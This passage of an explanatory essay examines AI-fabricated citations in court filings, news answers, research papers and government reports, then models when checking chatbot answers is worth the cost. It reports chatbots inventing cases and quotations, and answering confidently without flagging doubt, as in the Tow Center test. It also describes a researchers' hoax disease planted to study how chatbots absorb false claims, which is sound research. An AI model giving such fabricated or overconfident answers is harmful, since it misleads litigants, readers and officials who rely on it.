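| Certificate of verification | Finding and reading every authority | Careless or false certificates, and later edits |
| Automatic check by the court | Answering false alarms | Real cases that do not support the argument |

The first three responses apply only after someone finds an error, so they don't burden careful users. Fee awards also compensate the people who did the checking. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The largest figure Vaquill found for a case involving an American lawyer was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The judge in that case found that the lawyers had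 deleted invented cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support.

Several judges have tied the penalty to how honestly a lawyer responded. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This approach rewards lawyers who admit errors early, as Gottlieb did, without burdening careful users.

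Some penalties fall on clients instead. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer repeatedly submitted false citations and the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. A client usually cannot tell whether a brief cites real cases. In *Sandoval*, the court removed the lawyer and let the appeal continue, which protected the client better.

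Disclosure rules affect everyone who uses AI, however well they use it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Standing Order Establishing Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires any party in Judge Margaret Strickland's cases, with or without a lawyer, to name the AI tool used and certify that they have checked the document's accuracy. A New Mexico state judge has imposed a similar order that covers even edits, according to the company blog Kaizen. Under that order, a person who used ChatGPT to correct their English would have to disclose it at the top of the document. If judges read such filings with more suspicion, people would have a reason not to disclose. Disclosure is also a weak sign of whether a filing is accurate, and it will become weaker as more people use AI.

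A duty to verify addresses fabricated citations fairly directly. Connecticut's courts now require anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing, including self-represented litigants, to check all the citations, authorities and evidence it produced. If they don't, the court may decide the case against them, according to the text reproduced by the legal directory Chambers. Checking a brief that cites 15 cases takes an hour and a half if each case takes six minutes to find and read. Careful lawyers would spend that time anyway, so the rule adds little to their work.

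The same rule can be much harder to follow for someone without a lawyer, because some decisions are available only in paid databases. They could safely leave those cases out, but that might weaken a good argument. Free access to Westlaw or Lexis at a courthouse or public library would reduce this disadvantage. A certificate would not have stopped Gottlieb's error either, since he believed he had checked everything.

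Courts can also limit the certificate requirement to people who have already filed false citations. In *Parker v. Labat*, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every later filing that the lawyer had personally checked the citations, according to Charlotin. A judge in Montana told a self-represented litigant to file paper copies of every authority cited. These orders don't affect other users, but printing every case can be expensive for someone with little money.

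Courts could take over the work of checking citations by using software to look up each one when someone files a document and list those it could not find. The software would treat every filing alike, so nobody would have to admit to using AI, and it would expose invented cases like *Varghese* before the opponent had paid a lawyer to search for them. However, false alarms were common when Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested GPT-5 as a checker. If a flag led only to a request for a copy of the case, an honest filer could usually respond in a few minutes, but an automatic penalty would hurt people who relied on real cases that are obscure and poorly indexed.

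Of these options, automatic checks followed by a request for a copy seem the fairest to people without lawyers, provided the court helps those who can't get a copy. They wouldn't catch invented testimony or misrepresented decisions, so courts would still need penalties for people who fail to check their filings.

### England and Wales, and judges' own errors

Judges in England and Wales have mainly dealt with fabricated citations by relying on lawyers' existing duties. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, done partly with AI, and 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to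 start them. It also warned that penalties could range from a public rebuke to referral to the police, and that guidance alone was not enough to stop the problem.

The judiciary of England and Wales takes a gentler approach to people without lawyers in guidance first issued in 2023. The guidance tells judges that a chatbot may be the only help some of these people get, and that they rarely have the skills to verify its answers. Judges may ask litigants whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made, and should tell them that they are responsible for what they submit. The database lists no penalty for a self-represented taxpayer who cited four invented decisions in a British tax case, which was added in January 2026.

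Judges and their staff have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a senator that AI had contributed to errors in orders they had since withdrawn. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity. One of the 50 January entries in the database lists four invented cases and identifies a judge in India as the person who used AI.

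A judge can also adopt an invented case from a lawyer's filing. In a San Diego dog custody dispute, a lawyer cited fake cases and the judge relied on them, according to Kaizen. The appeals court said both sides had failed to verify them. An invented case is more dangerous in a judge's order than in a brief, because it can decide the outcome and later readers have good reason to trust an official ruling. The losing party may have to pay for an appeal to correct it. Rules that require only the parties to check their citations therefore don't cover judges, whose mistakes matter most.

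### What AI offers people without a lawyer

The case for letting self-represented litigants use ChatGPT is that, as Pfefferkorn points out, most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, so many must choose between a chatbot and no help at all. For a tenant facing eviction, ChatGPT can explain each paragraph of the notice, arrange her account by date and draft questions for the court clerk. She can check most of this against the notice, her own records or the clerk's answer, without having to judge whether a precedent applies.

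An AI tool that looked up each cited case could also help her question an opponent's filing by giving her a short list of cases to check. The groups supporting the Connecticut tenant argued that invented citations particularly harm self-represented people, who may lack the time or resources to find them in a 60-page brief and may assume that the brief is accurate. Because the tool can raise false alarms, she would have to look up each flagged case before accusing anybody.

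Charlotin lists only failures, so his database can't show how often ChatGPT has helped someone meet a deadline or find a valid defence. Researchers could measure that benefit with a legal version of the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Chatbots brought no benefit in that trial, but the comparison group could use the National Health Service's website, and free legal information is often harder to understand.

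Judges often treat self-represented litigants leniently. Of the 30 in the January decisions, 15 received a warning, sometimes with another order. One was fined $500 and another had to pay costs. In a Texas family case, nearly all the decisions cited in one party's brief appeared to be fictitious, but the court still considered the merits of the appeal. In Florida, a magistrate judge recommended no sanctions for a man who had tried to correct his errors.

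One woman used ChatGPT to produce a "Legal Analysis Report" that contained invented citations and misstated the law. A federal judge in Michigan refused to consider it for those reasons and denied her motion. In a Texas case involving ChatGPT, a judge recommended a dismissal that would prevent the plaintiff from suing again. Opponents, some of whom have little money themselves, also have to pay their lawyers to look for cases that don't exist.

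In New Mexico, judges are drafting separate AI guidelines for self-represented litigants, lawyers and court staff, according to KANW (2026). The most useful rule for people without lawyers would be to cite only cases they have opened and read. Many of the documents they file, such as complaints and witness statements, consist mainly of facts and may need no case citations. A tenant who describes what happened, attaches her rent receipts and leaves out ChatGPT's precedents gives the judge evidence to consider and avoids the error found in most of the database's entries.

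## What happens when fabricated material reaches news, research and government reports

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases cited against them because it could win them the lawsuit. In other settings, few people have such a strong reason to check. Checking is left to editors, peer reviewers and fact-checkers, or to people who happen to see their name on something they never wrote.

### News answers without an editor

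*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC, tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, put 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. The table shows the percentage of answers with significant problems.

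| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Gemini raised the totals considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers would have had a significant problem, and 18% a significant sourcing problem. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. One of the two links it gave led to Wikipedia's page about Yle. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy.

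When a newspaper gets a story wrong, the people in it often complain, but a chatbot shows its answer only to the person who asked. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent 38 years in prison. The BBC article it cited said that the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police and expected such an error to bring a complaint. If the BBC had published that sentence, the police could have asked for a correction, but in ordinary use they would never have known what ChatGPT wrote.

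The study has some limits. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have caused sourcing problems that an ordinary question would not. The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also did not rate articles by human reporters in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 45%.

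An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison. The EBU reports that, for the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, but the first round used a paid version and the second used the free one.

The EBU seems not to have repeated the study in 2026. It was still citing the October 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. The closest thing to an update is a smaller British test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many reliably, but sometimes gave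 outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The test's questions and scoring differ too much from the EBU's to show whether the 45% figure has fallen.

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center ran a simpler test of whether chatbots can identify the article that a passage came from. They gave eight search chatbots excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. It identified only one of the ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner has a content deal with OpenAI.

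The researchers ran each query once, and some publishers blocked the chatbots' crawlers, so a few failures were unavoidable. But a chatbot can respond that it couldn't find an article. The researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among the first three results, so someone looking for the source of one could have found it faster by pasting the excerpt into a search engine. The models behind these chatbots have since changed, so the test is weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

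### Invented references in research papers

In research, the closest equivalent to an opposing lawyer is a peer reviewer. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its program searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and its staff checked those it could not find. The fabricated references appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers, and many presumably knew a good deal about how language models fail.

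Some of the fabricated references were hard to spot, such as one whose identifier led to a real paper by other people. Others were obvious, but reviewers missed even one that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", probably because few reviewers read the reference list closely. In a survey of researchers by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GhostCite*, 2026), 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 42% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

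Reviewers gain nothing from finding a fabricated reference. When one names real researchers, usually prominent ones, they are the people best placed to notice it, but they may benefit because it adds to their citation counts.

Other conference audits had similar results. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 contained at least one non-existent reference. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed fabrications at the main American conference on computing education rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

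### How audits count fakes, and how they go wrong

An automated audit can greatly overstate how many citations are fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any real work. After a reader questioned the figure, İlter repeated the audit and, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), corrected the rate to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The first program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text corrupted valid identifiers, while the second audit used the papers' source files. The first program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

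Even carefully designed programs flag far more references than turn out to be fake, so researchers have to check the flagged references by hand. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Audit | References flagged | Confirmed as invalid or fabricated | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 | 30 | 6% |
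| İlter, first pass of the corrected audit | 49 | 5 | 10% |

Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to check by hand what its program had flagged. This kind of checking removes false alarms but can't find fakes the program missed. In İlter's corrected audit, the first pass missed eight of the 13 fakes because their titles resembled those of real papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the rate of hallucinated references without judging individual ones. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological journal articles, and searched for each title in large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers treated the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline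 and counted only the excess. If 1% of references failed to match in 2022 and 1.4% failed in 2025, for example, they would attribute 0.4% to hallucination. Errors from reading PDFs, which ruined İlter's first audit, cancel out as long as they stay constant.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. They assume that the trend to August continued to December, and nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of recent papers. Some of the excess could also be real works too new or obscure for the indexes, if authors now cite more of them. But the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI use,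 which supports the researchers' explanation. They consider the total an underestimate, partly because their test would not catch a real title with invented authors.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among many sound ones. This makes the problem harder for readers to spot than if it were confined to a few obviously bad papers. A list with 40 real references and one fake looks trustworthy, and checking three or four of them will usually miss the fake.

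Publishers have responded mainly with rules. *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE require authors to disclose AI use, but disclosure doesn't show whether a reference exists. The organisers of ICLR, another AI conference, issued guidelines that warn against fabricated citations. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate number of papers with untraceable references, though they don't set out to audit references, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of fabricated references get through. Journals catch few of the rest. When the researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, 85% of the suspected fabrications remained.

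Ansari recommends that conferences automatically check references when papers are submitted, and 70% of Xu's survey respondents strongly supported the idea. Because false alarms are this common, a flagged reference should lead only to a request for a copy of the source or a link to it, as with court filings.

### Government reports and a book

Reports for governments have no opposing side to check their sources, and usually no anonymous reviewers. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about a system that automatically penalises people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department replaced the report with a corrected version,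 in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte also refunded part of its fee, about A$98,000 according to Ansari. The department said the recommendations still stood.

The same year, a White House commission published a report on children's health that cited several nonexistent studies. Reporters at the news site NOTUS discovered this by trying to find the studies and contacting the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them that she had not written the paper listed under her name. Officials called the errors formatting problems and corrected the references, but did not fully explain how the errors had occurred.

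Both errors were found because somebody knew the researcher or could telephone her. An official who reads such a report to decide on a policy usually relies on its reference list as a non-expert, even if they never open ChatGPT. The reports were corrected only after publication, when other people could already have relied on them.

A hired fact-checker is a closer equivalent to the opposing lawyer, but using one did not keep invented quotations out of *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's May 2026 book about how AI affects truth. Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude for research. He has said that he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Five days after publication, *The New York Times* asked him about several quotations that looked false or misattributed. The next evening, he confirmed that AI had invented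 them, took responsibility and promised corrections.

The errors varied in seriousness. The journalist Kara Swisher objected to being credited with words she had never said, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that her quotation misrepresented her views. Another quotation was attributed to a book by Meredith Broussard but came from a radio interview. A fourth included words that Lee McIntyre hadn't used, though he said they matched his opinion. Only the people quoted could have quickly judged all of these errors.

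Kyle Orland of *Ars Technica* suggested that the check failed partly because fact-checkers are used to assuming that authors copy quotations word for word, so they may focus on other claims. That assumption made sense when quotations came from recordings and books, but a chatbot can make up a sentence and put quotation marks around it. *Wired* said that its fact-checkers had verified every quotation in the excerpt it published. An excerpt is much shorter than a book, but their work suggests that the book's quotations could also have been verified if someone had checked each one. Rosenbaum now proposes doing this for books researched with AI.

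### How a published error becomes a source

An invented claim in a published paper or report can mislead its readers and also spread to other sources. A chatbot may later find the page through a search and cite it, with a working link, as evidence for the claim. The page may also become training text for later models. Or a person may copy the reference into another paper, which gives it a second apparent source. In each case, checking that the citation exists would no longer expose the error.

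Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease, bixonimania, to test part of the route by which fabricated material spreads. The disease supposedly comes from the blue light of screens and causes sore eyes and darkened skin around them. The team described it in a blog post in March 2024 and in two preprints that spring. They left clues for human readers that it was fake: the lead author's university does not exist, the acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy, and the funding comes partly from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*.

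Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said excessive blue light caused it. By 2026, chatbots were also suggesting it as a diagnosis to people who had only listed symptoms. *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, published a paper that cited one of the preprints, then retracted the paper in March 2026. After *Nature* reported the hoax in April, several chatbots began to give correct answers.

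The experiment shows that a published falsehood can reach chatbots' answers and the scientific literature. However, people planted this one deliberately, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's own invention would spread the same way. It was also an easy case because the word was new, and a search for it could return only the planted pages and whatever copied them. An invented side effect of ibuprofen would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages about the drug.

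Evidence on propaganda suggests that chatbots handle false claims better when they can find published rebuttals. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that chatbots still cited Russian propaganda. But when NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, popular chatbots mostly debunked them. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots avoided repeating falsehoods better than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda has usually been rebutted in print or online, but bixonimania had no published rebuttal until the *Nature* article, and a fabricated reference in an obscure paper may never get one.

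A complete loop would require a chatbot's error to get into print and then reappear in another chatbot's answer. The first half is well documented, since Zhao and colleagues measured it across millions of papers. The best evidence for the whole loop is a single reference among the NeurIPS fabrications, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari found the same invented reference in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari concludes that a language model probably learned it from that preprint and reproduced it. But the NeurIPS authors, or a chatbot with web search, could have copied it directly from the preprint, and nobody has shown where the reference first came from.

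The claim that fabricated references will corrupt future models is even weaker. Zhao and colleagues argue that these references will probably end up in training data, because developers train models on the same open papers, but they did not test what models learn from them. In three of the four collections, under half a percent of references are fabricated. A model is most likely to learn a fabricated reference that many papers repeat.

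Repeated fabrications already make references harder to check. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar, because it lists works that other papers cite even when it has no copy of them. The researchers accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fabrication that enough authors copied would have passed their check. A reader who finds a title in Google Scholar should therefore make sure that the entry leads to an actual paper or a publisher's page, since the citations can all come from people who never saw the work.

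### Human errors before chatbots

People often misquoted and miscited their sources long before ChatGPT. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared citations with the papers they cited. About 25% of the citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. The articles had gone through peer review, and nearly all their authors were specialists.

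People have also long copied citations from other papers. Xu and colleagues cite work by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who estimated that authors had taken a substantial share of their citations from other papers' reference lists without consulting the original. An error could therefore spread from paper to paper even if no one used a language model.

The defence of chatbots therefore has some force for unsupported citations. In the 2025 DeepResearch Bench test, 22% of the citations from OpenAI's deep research did not support the claims they were attached to, which is not obviously worse than the 25% for medical articles. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because different judges applied different standards to different kinds of text. But they suggest that a reader who would never rely on an unchecked ChatGPT citation should also be wary of an unchecked citation in a journal.

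The defence is much weaker for fabricated references. Among the papers that Xu and colleagues audited, the share containing an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier figure includes two years in which authors could already use ChatGPT, so the rate due to people alone may have been lower. Zhao and colleagues reached their estimate of 147,000 after subtracting the errors that people were making before chatbots.

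When a human author exaggerates a real study, readers can open the study, see what it found, and may still learn something useful about the question. But the trial by Hartwell and Osei does not exist, so the woman with the sore back has nothing to read. If three later papers had copied the reference, she would probably have spent even longer looking for it.

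## How reliable ChatGPT would have to be to use without checking

Few people check a calculator's arithmetic, although they could do so with a pencil. As ChatGPT's errors become rarer, people should also be able to reasonably act on more of its answers without checking them. How rare the errors have to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much work a check takes.

### What people expect of ordinary software

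People trust ordinary software partly because they can predict how it will behave. The same input gives the same result, most failures are visible, the maker documents the limits, and someone can find and fix faults. The table compares four tools on these points.

| | Calculator | Spreadsheet | Map application | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same result | Yes | Yes, unless a formula uses the date or random numbers | Mostly, though traffic can change the route | Often not |
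| Visible failures | Usually an error message | Error codes for impossible formulas, but not for wrong ones | Often, when the road doesn't match the map | Rarely |
| Documented limits | Number of digits | Number of digits, size of the sheet | A circle showing how uncertain the user's position is | General warnings and average error rates |
| Repair | The maker corrects the design | The maker corrects the program, the user corrects the formula | The maker corrects the map | A new model, which may make other errors |

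Language models can give different results on the same task even when developers try to remove chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempt 191 tasks, such as web research and airline customer service, five times each. Where they could, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Results still varied, which the researchers attribute to causes such as rounding and server load. They scored each task's consistency as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. All the models had low or modest consistency, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

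Ordinary software can fail silently too. Excel used to turn the gene name SEPT2 into a date, and Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta reported in 2016 that about a fifth of genetics papers with gene lists in Excel files contained such errors. But the conversion followed a rule, so researchers could search for the errors. The committee that names human genes renamed the affected ones, and Microsoft later let users turn the conversion off. In 2012, Apple's new Maps app put the Australian town of Mildura in a national park about 70 kilometres away, and police had to help stranded drivers. Apple corrected the town's location, which fixed the error for every later user.

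OpenAI can't correct the advice about the four-hour gap in the same way, because no single entry in the model contains it. Further training can make ChatGPT less likely to give that advice, but it can also change answers that were right.

The Pentium division flaw shows how little error people will accept in a tool they expect to be exact. In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that Intel's new processor got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The flaw affected about one in 9 billion random divisions, and Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter it once every 27,000 years. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, and after IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked and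 took a $475 million charge to cover the cost.

The flaw in Intel's chip would never have harmed most owners. But they had bought the chip expecting exact arithmetic, they couldn't tell when a division had gone wrong, and Intel could make a chip without the flaw.

People also use tools that fail far more often. A web search can return outdated or false pages, and hardly anyone would want Google withdrawn for that. Search results come with no guarantee of accuracy, and they show who published each page. ChatGPT's answers read more like entries in a reference work, so its users may expect them to be more accurate than search results.

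### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. People who don't check lose *pL* on average. People who do check pay *c*, and still lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average to errors that the check misses. Skipping the check is therefore cheaper when

*pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*,

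which simplifies to

*p* < *c*/(*dL*).

A five-minute check costs $1.67 if the reader's time is worth $20 an hour. The table shows how low the error rate must be to justify skipping the check, assuming it catches 90% of errors.

| Loss from acting on an error | Skip the check if the error rate is below | Or one wrong answer in about |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18.5% | 5 |
| $100 | 1.85% | 54 |
| $1,000 | 0.185% | 540 |
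| $5,000 | 0.037% | 2,700 |

A model that gets one answer in ten wrong is reliable enough to choose a $10 paperback without checking, but one error in a thousand is too many when $5,000 is at stake. OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses. By the same formula, a five-minute check at that error rate is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than about $32.

A high threshold does not always mean that an answer is safe. The threshold also rises when checking becomes worse value, because it catches fewer errors or takes longer, even if the answer is just as risky. If a reader catches only 30% of errors, the threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 0.037% to 0.11%. The woman with the sore back spent 39 minutes checking an answer with five citations, which would cost $13 at the same hourly rate and raise the threshold to 0.29%.

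Checking is also a waste if no result would change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested this with 74 scenarios in which a language model could pay to test an unreliable partner before relying on it. Paying was worthwhile in 42 scenarios and wasteful in 32. In one of those 32, the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it. The scenarios were constructed and models made the decisions, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often checking is wasteful in everyday life. But the same reasoning applies to people. If the woman has already decided to take no ibuprofen until she has spoken to her pharmacist, she gains nothing by looking up ChatGPT's references first.

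Some people already check answers according to the consequences of a possible error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of participants described doing this, while 11% did not check at all. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. Potential harm and lack of knowledge are good reasons to check, but an answer that seems logical can still be wrong, because hallucinations are plausible by definition.

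### When another source is the better choice

The threshold compares only two options, and a user can also leave ChatGPT out. Let *a* be the cost of asking ChatGPT and reading the reply, *w* the cost of getting an answer elsewhere, and *r* the chance that the other source is wrong. The average costs are then:

- ChatGPT without a check: *a* + *pL*
- ChatGPT with a check: *a* + *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*
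- Another source: *w* + *rL*

Suppose ChatGPT takes two minutes to use and is wrong 5% of the time, while a pharmacist takes 15 minutes to reach and is wrong 0.1% of the time. The check is the same as before. The table gives the average cost of each option with these invented figures.

| Loss from acting on an error | ChatGPT, unchecked | ChatGPT, checked | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.17 | $2.38 | $5.01 |
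| $100 | $5.67 | $2.83 | $5.10 |
| $5,000 | $250.67 | $27.33 | $10.00 |

ChatGPT's error rate is the same in every row, but each option is cheapest in one of them. In the $5,000 row, checking is well worth its cost, but the errors it misses still make ChatGPT more expensive than the pharmacist. If the only alternative were a neighbour who takes three minutes to ask and is wrong 10% of the time, ChatGPT would be the better choice in every row, with a check in the lower two rows.

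No single error rate can therefore be low enough for everyone. A wrong answer about lisinopril and ibuprofen might lose a student a mark on a quiz, but it could lead the woman with the sore back to damage her kidneys. ChatGPT cannot distinguish between them if they type the same question. A confidence target built into the model has the same weakness, because a target strict enough for her would make the model withhold many answers that the student could safely use.

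### What it takes to prove a low error rate

Even if ChatGPT's error rate fell to one answer in a thousand, a tester would have to grade thousands of answers to show it. With a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting *n* right answers in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. A tester who sees about 3,000 answers without an error can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For other low rates, the number of error-free answers needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Showing that the rate is below the 0.037% threshold for a $5,000 loss would take about 8,100.

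If one answer is wrong, the tester needs about 4,700 answers in total, rather than 3,000, to reach the same confidence about a rate of 0.1%. At five minutes each, one person would need 250 hours to grade 3,000 answers.

A user's own experience is weak evidence of ChatGPT's reliability. Someone who has had 50 good answers in a row can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. Even that assumes they would have noticed any error and that their next question will resemble the first 50.

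The calculation also depends on the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the tests they used because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. Like a grader's mistakes, errors in the key matter most when the model's error rate is very low.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence may no longer be valid once the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model in May 2026 and changed the default for free users again in August, so 3,000 good answers in April would have been weak evidence of its reliability in September.

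A test of ChatGPT would have to cover its web search and the way people put their questions, as well as the model itself. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is wrong even though each part seems to have worked.

Some industries need error rates too low to prove by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets it. Aircraft engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and add backups. Intel's engineers could similarly work out which divisions the Pentium's missing table entries would affect. Nobody can yet work out from a language model's parameters which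 questions it will get wrong, so evidence about ChatGPT's reliability has to come mainly from testing it.

### How a low average can hide bad areas

A model can pass a long test and still be unreliable on the one subject a user needs. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares the things an AI system knows to the pylons of a bridge. The system has to guess between pylons, and longer spans are more dangerous. In the example, half the spans are two metres long and half are eight, so the average span is five metres. But people crossing the bridge cover 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average length of the span beneath them is 6.8 metres. Someone who considers six metres the limit would wrongly conclude from the five-metre average that the bridge is safe enough.

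Gans also gives a formula for this, in which using the system for a question is worth 1 − σ²/*q* and not using it is worth 0. Here σ² is the expected squared error, and *q* is larger when mistakes matter less. In his model, the average σ² on a span is a sixth of its length. If *q* is 1, a question is worth 0.67 on average on a short span and −0.33 on a long one. A user who can't tell the spans apart would lose 0.13 per question by always relying on the system, and should avoid it. A user who can tell them apart would rely on it only for the short spans and gain 0.13 per question.

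Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of the bridge. Gans uses this to explain why models can keep improving and still surprise people with their errors. The five-metre average is lower than 6.8 metres because it gives every span equal weight. A test based on a random sample of real questions would avoid that problem, but the woman still couldn't tell from its average whether her question about two drugs falls on a long span.

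She would need a signal for each answer, and models have made uneven progress on this. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after finishing a task. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the success rate. But on the general research tasks, the ratings are no better than before at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they are worse. A model that gives 90% confidence to everything and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its ratings to decide which answers to check.

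### Fewer errors and less checking

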